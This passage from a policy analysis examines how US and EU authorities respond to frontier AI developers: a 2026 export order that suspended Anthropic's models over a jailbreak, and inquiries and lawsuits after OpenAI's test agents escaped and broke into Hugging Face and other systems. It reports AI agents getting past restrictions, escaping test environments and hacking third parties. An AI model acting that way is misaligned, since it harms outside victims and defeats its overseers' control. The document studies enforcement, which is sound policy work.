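By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his public statement, Lutnick did not present these promises as conditions. He wrote that the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to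 Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, although no law had required approval.

The order worked as pressure on one company. Anthropic obeyed within five hours of receiving the letter and changed its safeguards. The government then lifted the controls, in line with Schelling's view that compellence requires the pressure to end once the target complies.

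### What it cost customers and Anthropic

The order seems to have done only modest collateral harm, though nobody has measured most of it. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", which probably counts everyone who could have used it. After three days, few businesses can have depended on it heavily. The most exposed were those whose software switched automatically to the newest model, a risk that The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out. They could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept on sale, or move to a rival such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. There appear to be no public figures on how many did either, or on what the organizations defending critical infrastructure missed during their two weeks without Mythos 5.

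Five senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may over time turn to Chinese ones. They added that the share price of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the suspension. The increase shows at most what investors expected, and the senators did not say how many customers had switched.

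Anthropic's lost sales are also unknown, but its total revenue suggests an upper limit. In May the company put that revenue at $47 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion over 18 days, and the suspension affected only two of its products. Subscribers were also due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, so their use of it would have brought in no additional fees for more than half of the suspension.

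The whole suspension fell in the second quarter. Figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) imply revenue of about $11.5 billion for that quarter, more than twice the first quarter's. Growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was back on sale. Some customers may have held back because of the suspension, but growth that fast would probably have slowed anyway.

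The order didn't stop Anthropic's share sale. Soon after the order, the forecasting service FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, mainly because the company would have to explain the order to investors. Anthropic priced them on 18 November at $83, above its proposed range, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). No one can know what price they would have fetched without the order. Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*).

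### The February order to federal agencies

The government had already acted against Anthropic in February, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label no American business had received before. The designation barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them on Pentagon work.

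The conflict arose because the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither side gave way. The Pentagon had an arguable case, because an army may not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations its software can support. The supply-chain label is harder to defend with that argument, because it also restricted what other companies could use.

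Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The dispute was still open as the company prepared to list its shares, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. This is the department's own figure, and it doesn't show how far civilian agencies complied. Other parts of the government were meanwhile working closely with the company. Commerce's AI testing centre examined Fable 5's safeguards, and the exemption of 26 June reportedly gave some government agencies access to Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Testing a model is different from buying it, but officials evidently did not want to do without Anthropic altogether.

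### Neither measure punished a known violation

The June order was more like a product recall than a punishment. Before 12 June, Anthropic needed no licence to offer Fable 5, and the president's review scheme was voluntary. Anthropic had also been free to decline the contract terms it turned down in February. Lutnick attached penalties only to disobeying the order.

This limits what the two cases can show about sanctions, because time inconsistency was hardly an obstacle in either. When Lutnick signed his letter, the harm he feared had not yet happened, and he could expect the order to reduce the risk. The Pentagon, too, expected to end up with suppliers that accepted its terms. Officials who readily stop a model they think is dangerous may still hesitate a year later to punish its developer for releasing it.

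Politics may also have made it easier for the government to act. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, and some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out, but an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. The government also treated OpenAI with some caution. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at first, because officials had asked it to. This was a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, though OpenAI may have cooperated because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

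### Whether rivals made action cheaper

For ordinary users, the nearest substitute for Fable 5 was Anthropic's own previous model. Competition mattered more to the Pentagon, which could not have moved two-thirds of its work in under four months without other suppliers. Some uses were apparently slower to move, since a third of the work remained.

According to an official who spoke to Axios, Mythos 5 had no equal on the market. The government restored it to its most important users four days before it released Fable 5. Officials who weigh collateral harm would be expected to do this, since the defenders of critical infrastructure had the most to lose. But those users had also been vetted, which made them the safest to readmit, so we can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right.

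The June order shows that officials will accept minor collateral harm even when the company is very large. A six-month order against every Anthropic model would have been a much harder test of that willingness. Customers would have lost the older models they had built their systems around, and rivals would have needed enough spare computing power to serve all those customers at once.

### Discretion and fixed rules

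Lutnick's order was discretionary. He decided after the event what Anthropic had to do and when it had done enough, whereas a rule would have set both in advance. With a technology this new, discretion has the advantage of letting officials respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw. It also let Lutnick act within a day of the warning.

The order's weakness as a deterrent is that companies cannot tell which conduct will keep them safe, so they have no assurance that being careful will protect them. Suppose a recall would cost a developer $1 billion, and the developer expects one after 35% of careless launches and 30% of careful ones. Careful testing then saves it only $50 million per launch on average, so it has no reason to spend more than that on testing. If a clear rule cut the risk after a careful launch to 5%, testing would save an average of $300 million.

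When officials have discretion, the same developer might do better by courting them. If good relations with the White House lowered its risk from 30% to 10%, they would be worth $200 million, four times as much as the testing. One person familiar with the June order predicted to Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 fits that prediction. It may also have made the launch safer, since officials saw the model's abilities beforehand. But a developer that has learned to ask permission has not necessarily learned what makes a model safe, and it may stop asking once those officials leave.

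Both Anthropic and the five senators wanted rules set in law. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. The senators asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company could answer the evidence against it. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use its existing regulations to publish a control stating the technical thresholds that concern it.

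Anthropic has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first count if weaker models could really do the same. A government could announce in advance the score at which a developer must withdraw a model, so that officials and the company would have a narrower question to argue about when a jailbreak is found. But the companies drafting the scale are among those it would bind, so the government would need to set that threshold itself and have its own experts do the scoring.

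## The official response to OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic a month earlier to try to prevent a harm, but in this case officials had to decide whether to punish a large developer for harm that had already happened. By early December, several authorities had opened inquiries and California had sued, but none appears to have fined OpenAI.

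### Inquiries from July to October

Above the Law reports that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first detected the intrusion and learned a few days later that OpenAI's models were behind it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and had been open about its findings, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Criminal investigators mostly work in private, so outsiders can't easily tell how far they pursued the matter.

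State attorneys general acted more openly. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). By mid-August, more than a dozen attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents (Axios, 2026, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). These steps required little of OpenAI beyond lawyers' time, though a request to preserve documents usually means that a lawsuit is possible.

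Senators have only asked questions and proposed a bill. On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October (Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had continued testing after it noticed rogue behaviour. His subcommittee can embarrass OpenAI but has no power to fine it. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. The same week, Senator Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would be very costly for every developer, but even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have failed in Congress (Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question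 OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power. On 30 September it confirmed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A source told Axios that the agency also planned to question their top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Such investigations can end in civil penalties, but *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency would not say whether it had found a violation or what it might do about one.

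Australia began an inquiry into OpenAI's access to a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face breach. The inquiry imposes no penalty by itself, but Australia has less to lose than the United States from a penalty that hurts OpenAI's investors and suppliers, so its decision on whether to impose one will be a useful comparison.

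### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, it includes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called it a statement of principles and standards, with voluntary commitments. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump, when asked whether the accord was binding, said it was "morally" binding.

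The accord imposed no penalty on OpenAI for the breach and threatened none for another. It could still indirectly help the FTC, which has authority over deceptive business practices. If a company publicly promises an outside audit and then avoids one, the agency could argue that the promise deceived its customers. The accord also didn't end the federal inquiry, which the FTC confirmed only a day later (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). However, the FTC's chairman also sits on a White House AI task force that, in Engadget's view, is more concerned with American leadership of the industry than with regulating it.

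### Two lawsuits

A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on the day of the accord. It asked for no damages but wants a court order barring OpenAI and the agents it builds from entering other people's computers without permission. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group relies on California's anti-hacking law and claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

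California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, this was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair and fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were strictly controlled while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

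Bonta's suit threatens a real cost, but its size depends on how a court counts violations. It asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and names two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be

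80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

At its 2025 revenue rate, OpenAI would take in that much in roughly 15 minutes. If a court instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled, the penalty for a million customers would be $5 billion.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. Those profits may be hard to calculate, since the company runs at a loss and says a research model it never intended to release mainly caused the breach. An order on how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money, because the company could then be in contempt of court if its agents escaped again.

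### Why no penalty had followed by December

The simplest explanation is that investigations take time. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI's announcement, which is quick for a case this technical, and IBTimes UK noted in November that no court had ruled on his claims. If delay is the only reason, penalties should follow once the courts and the FTC have finished. If officials are being lenient, the inquiries are more likely to end without action, or in settlements that cost OpenAI almost nothing even where the evidence was good.

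Criminal law is also hard to apply to the breach. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites law firms that say no court has decided how to find intent when an AI program breaks in by itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the same intrusion would probably have violated the act if a person had carried it out. It sees a possible gap in the law because it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system is, or should be, an offence.

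In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI and how the breach differs from the Morris worm, a program that escaped from a student's experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. A jury convicted the student, Robert Morris, under the same act. One difference is that Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it meant its agents to stay inside the test environment. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that this difference doesn't matter.

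An appeals court complicated the question on 5 August, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. It held that when a customer sends Perplexity's agent to Amazon's website, the customer is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says this may protect developers under both the federal act and the California law that LASST relies on. But OpenAI set its agents' task itself, with no outside customer, so the court's reasoning might make OpenAI responsible.

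These problems do much less to explain the absence of civil penalties. A California law, AB 316, stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court can often infer fault from the circumstances, as it might when a driverless car runs a red light. Bonta's suit doesn't depend on the federal act. Legislators could test whether the criminal law was the obstacle by creating an offence of recklessly letting an AI system escape. If prosecutors still did nothing after a similar breach, something else would be holding them back.

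OpenAI would be too important to sanction if states feared the damage from sanctioning it. California should fear this more than any other state, because it attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it through OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus, but Bonta still sued OpenAI. Other states had also acted against the company on other matters. Florida had opened a criminal investigation in April over a gunman's use of ChatGPT (ConsumerAffairs, 2026), and at least eight states had sued over harm to the chatbot's users.

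But none of Bonta's reported requests would take ChatGPT offline. He is asking for safer testing and for money, which would do customers little harm. The suit shows that officials will seek sanctions that do little collateral harm, but not whether they would seek severe ones. Internal memos in which officials weighed the effect on customers or the state budget would be the best evidence that they feared such harm. It would also be evidence if officials demanded a shutdown after a similar breach by a small developer, but not at OpenAI.

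Officials may instead have been lenient with OpenAI because it admitted what had happened. The company published a detailed report on the breach and, on 16 September, adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents. It also let two researchers from METR, an AI research organisation, and one from Redwood Research spend six days examining the breach. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) explains that their assessment did not establish when OpenAI first knew about its agents' behaviour. That timing matters a great deal to any claim of recklessness.

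Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. He says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), relaying NBC, reports his allegation that OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators. OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively. If cooperation earns leniency, the authorities that received the least cooperation should be the harshest. California fits that pattern, since it complained of stonewalling and was the first to sue, but one state is weak evidence.

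Hugging Face's attitude can explain only a little of the official response. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not sue, and instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power and "radical transparency" (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). His decision spared OpenAI a claim for damages from the most obvious plaintiff, but it did not stop Bonta or LASST from acting. LASST's complaint also lists other victims, including the software repository RubyGems, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked in May. If one of those victims sued and won damages, Delangue's restraint would look more important.

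### Whether reputation can do the work of sanctions

OpenAI slowed its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after another agent got past its restrictions. At the end of that month it delayed the launch of its newest model. Altman said in November that the breach had been a complete mistake, and that OpenAI had moved 25% of its product engineers to safety work in its first "safety sprint" (Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026)). These measures probably hurt OpenAI more than anything the authorities had done by then.

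One could conclude that reputation and customers already discipline developers. Businesses won't want agents that might attack someone else's servers, and a company that loses their trust loses revenue long before a court rules. This penalty has an advantage in the two-step model of deterrence because no official has to decide to impose it. Customers leave to protect themselves, so they have no reason to relent for the public's sake.

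However, customers can react only to what they know. If OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents out of 80, as Bonta alleges, roughly two-thirds of them could not affect its reputation. The undisclosed incidents may well have been minor, and Altman said in September that Hugging Face was still the most serious case the company had seen. But a company that expects to lose customers over each disclosure has a reason to disclose less. A regulator with subpoena powers can ask for the incidents the company left out.

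The pauses may have been a response to legal pressure rather than to customers. The FTC had opened its investigation in the summer, and state attorneys general were demanding documents by August, so OpenAI may have slowed down partly to look responsible to them. If so, the pauses are evidence that even a vague legal threat has some effect, and developers might be less careful without it. A developer that paused after a similar breach when no authority was investigating would be better evidence that concern for reputation influences developers.

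A company can also reverse a voluntary step whenever it likes. On 2 December, while Bonta's suit was still at an early stage, OpenAI announced a deal to expand access to its Astra models to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI said it had improved its safeguards, and the decision may have been sensible. But OpenAI does not appear to have needed outside approval, and competition gives every developer a reason to resume early. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned in September that the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on safety.

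Some critics claim that developers seek closer ties with government to limit their liability. Altman complained in November that companies face accusations of trying to capture their regulators when they talk about extra precautions. The accord could help a developer defend itself in court, since it might argue that it had met standards the White House endorsed. But the reported terms grant no immunity, and Bonta sued OpenAI seven weeks after Altman signed. Good relations with the White House offer little protection against a state attorney general or a private plaintiff unless Congress overrides the state laws they use.

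## Fines and release bans in the AI laws of the EU and US states

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on California's general consumer law, which allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The European Union, California and New York have also written penalties specifically for companies that develop powerful AI models. In the EU, a fine can reach 3% of a company's yearly turnover, and officials can try to take a model off the market. California and New York cap fines at fixed amounts of no more than a few million dollars per violation.

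### What each law allows

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fine providers of general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or supplies misleading answers, ignores a request to take measures, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Negligence is easier to prove than the intent that the American hacking statute requires, so the Commission could fine a company without establishing what an AI agent intended. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

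Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, gives the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission must then weigh the gravity and duration of the violation, along with any promises the company made under an approved code of practice. The company can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The possibility of an increase gives companies some reason to be cautious about appealing.

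The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold talks with the company, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Companies facing such requests also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 product safety rules, according to a recital of the AI Act in Springlex (2024), an unofficial online edition.

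A company that ignores a request to withdraw a model faces a fine with the same 3% ceiling. So a developer that would rather pay the fine than run a safety test might also rather pay it than withdraw a profitable model.

The Commission has a stronger power for emergencies under the July 2026 regulation. It may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It needs only a prima facie finding of a violation, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight, and it can act before opening formal proceedings. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because the regulation is supposed to set procedure and Article 93 refers only to requests. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that the draft created no new substantive obligations.

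California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The New York legislature first passed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law cut these to $1 million and $3 million. In both states the attorney general has to sue, so a judge decides on the penalty and the company can appeal. Neither state created a power to approve or block releases.

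| Law | Who acts | Finding required | Maximum fine | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | Intentional or negligent violation, including ignoring a request to withdraw a model | 3% of the preceding year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Court of Justice |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | Failure to publish or report as required, a false statement, or failure to follow the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | State courts |
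| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | Failure to file required reports, or a false statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State courts |

These laws set maximum penalties but do not require officials to impose any. Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires any fine to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but provides only that the Commission "may" impose one. In Schelling's terms, legislators have kept open the options that officials would find attractive after a violation. A firmer law could require the Commission to open proceedings within a fixed time after a serious incident, or to publish its reasons for not doing so.

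### How growth shrinks the European fine

Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, makes it possible to calculate the EU maximum for a frontier developer from its own accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $4,585 million for 2025, and American rules require a company to have the annual accounts in a prospectus audited. The maximum based on that year is

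3% × $4,585 million = $137.6 million

Anthropic's revenue has since grown to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, or about $184 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic would earn the maximum fine in about 18 hours. A company with steady revenue would need 11 days, or 3% of a year.

If a company's current annual revenue is g times that of the preceding year, the maximum fine as a share of current revenue is

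3% ÷ g

At the third-quarter rate Anthropic earns $67.8 billion a year, so g is 14.8 and the maximum is 0.2% of current revenue.

The maximum fine can depend heavily on the date of the decision. In EU competition law, the "preceding" year is the one before the Commission decides on the fine. If the same reading applies to the AI Act, the maximum depends on 2025 turnover for a fine imposed in December 2026, and on 2026 turnover for a fine imposed in January 2027. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. If its fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be $50.2 billion and the maximum will be about $1.5 billion, 11 times the maximum based on 2025 turnover. A delay of a few weeks could therefore make the threat much larger against a company growing this fast, although slow procedures usually weaken deterrence.

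Anthropic's growth may not last. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. If its revenue levelled off, the maximum fine would reach 3% of current sales within about a year, and if revenue fell, the maximum would exceed 3%. OpenAI has grown less since 2025, but its growth can't be calculated as precisely because its revenue of about $13 billion for that year comes from leaked accounts. Based on that figure, its maximum fine would be about $390 million.

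Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by eight days, and the model would bring in a tenth of Anthropic's current revenue. Losing all eight days' sales would cost the company $147 million, slightly more than the maximum fine on 2025 turnover. A manager thinking only of money would skip the test, even if certain of paying the full fine. The $1.5 billion maximum would deter the same manager if the chance of paying it were above 10%. Real delays probably cost less, because some customers would buy later and the company would save on computing.

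Anthropic's 2025 results include $1.5 billion for the *Bartz* settlement, which ended a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. These private claimants, who had their own money at stake, obtained about 11 times the maximum fine the Commission could have imposed for the same year. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so even a $1.5 billion fine would not bring it close to insolvency.

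### A million dollars in minutes

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $128,000 a minute. That would cover California's maximum fine of $1 million in just under eight minutes, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation in 23 minutes. In 2025 Anthropic needed almost two hours to take in $1 million, so California's maximum fine has shrunk by more than nine-tenths relative to the company's revenue without any change in the law.

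Prosecutors can seek penalties for multiple violations, but California would need to prove 138, each deserving the maximum, to match what the EU could impose based on 2025 turnover. A fixed sum also takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest company covered. A developer that has just reached SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold needs more than 17 hours to earn $1 million.

For a developer that loses such a case, later lawsuits may cost more than the fine, because a court's finding that it lied about its safety work could help customers or shareholders bring their own claims. State fines could be enough to get developers to file paperwork on time, since filing a report costs little, but they are much less likely to change a decision about when to release a model.

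### Why a market ban is harder

A fine mostly moves money, so officials can fine Anthropic $138 million without worrying much about harm to others. Withdrawing its models from the European market would cost the company far more, but it would also hurt hospitals, software firms and public agencies that use them.

A ban that might have been tolerable in 2025 would now disrupt many more businesses. Financial Express reports that by September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from just over 950 a year earlier. Around 250 had spent at least $10 million. More than half of the larger customers used both its programming platform and one of its applications, so they would have at least two products to replace. These figures are worldwide, however, and some European customers could switch to a rival quite easily.

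A ban may also fail to remove the model. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels research institute CEPS, notes that Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, but anyone could still download the weights. Copies of the weights can spread across websites in many countries, and the company has no practical way to recall them. CEPS suggests placing duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. This would make dangerous models harder to find but would not affect copies people already had.

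The two difficulties apply to different companies. A closed developer such as Anthropic can switch off its service, so a ban works technically but hurts customers. If a developer has released downloadable weights, many existing users can carry on after a ban, so the ban harms them less but also does less to reduce the danger.

Officials can avoid much of the harm to customers by acting before a release, when no hospital or business depends on the model yet. The Commission could use the interim powers in the EU's July regulation to do this, but it would need good information about the unreleased model and would have to accept the risk of delaying a useful model because of a mistaken fear.

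### Penalties between a fine and a ban

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described two ways to enforce safety standards for frontier models. Governments could empower a supervisory authority to identify and sanction violations, or they could require a licence to deploy such models and perhaps to develop them. The proposed standards included three options for a model: unrestricted release, release with safeguards, or no release. An authority that can demand extra safeguards is less likely to have to choose between a trivial fine and a shutdown. The EU has mostly followed the supervisory model, while the two states enforce disclosure through their courts.

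A daily penalty is one way to make a fine larger without imposing it all at once. The company pays for each day it delays compliance and stops paying when it complies, which gives it the continuing inducement that Schelling thought compellence required. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate. The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, allows up to 5% of average daily turnover. Applied to Anthropic's 2025 turnover, that would be

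5% × $4,585 million ÷ 365 = $628,000 a day

This daily fine is very small for a company earning $184 million a day, and it would take 219 days to add up to a one-off fine of 3%. Legislators could instead base the daily rate on revenue in the latest quarter. At 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the fine would be $9.2 million a day and the total would exceed the one-off maximum within 15 days.

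Penalties that rise with each violation are meant to deter the string of small breaches Schelling described. New York triples its maximum penalty after the first violation but doesn't raise it again. If the maximum started at $1 million and doubled each time, the tenth violation would cost up to $512 million, and officials could still start with penalties they were comfortable imposing. But rising penalties work only if officials record the early violations. If a regulator settles the first few cases without a finding, the company still faces only the maximum for a first violation.

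Holding executives personally liable would let officials punish a decision without cutting off access to a model. Neither Article 101 nor the two state laws provide for fines on individual executives, but Britain's Online Safety Act lets prosecutors charge senior managers in some cases when a company fails to give the regulator information. A million-dollar fine, which equals eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, would be a lot of money to most of its managers. However, prosecutors would have to show who knew what in a large organization. Companies may also reimburse fines unless the law forbids it, and people who fear prosecution may write less down. Liability for a specific duty, such as signing a truthful incident report, would be easier to prove than liability for an unsafe model.

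### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to PPC Land, enforcement starts in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers, sent its first formal questions within weeks of getting its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.

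One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, these requests are a preliminary step, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. A misleading answer can lead to a fine even if the original conduct would not have led to one.

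The Commission's first serious cases involve agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed the incidents with the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October and later confirmed an inquiry into both companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In early November the AI Office asked both companies for more detail. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explains that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had occurred in Europe. The Commission had learned of some from the press.

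That admission weakens the first part of the deterrence model, because officials cannot punish violations they don't know about. Virkkunen added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Fines for late reporting would not help much with incidents the companies didn't know about, but fines for poor monitoring might, since the Act also requires developers to monitor their models after release.

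Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that it applies only to models on the market, not to those still in testing. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The developers' lawyers could reply that breaking into someone's server does not place a model on the market. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, offer a different theory, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The case would then concern the companies' preparations rather than the escaped model, although the Act has exemptions for research.

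Those sources expected formal proceedings against both companies to begin in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have fined any developer of general-purpose models or ordered one to withdraw a model.

After four months, it is too early to call this leniency. The Commission's reading of the law is untested, and both companies have signed the code of practice, which the Commission may count in their favour when it sets a fine. If the Commission is still asking questions in 2028, after California's case has produced evidence in open court, it will be harder to explain this as delay rather than leniency.

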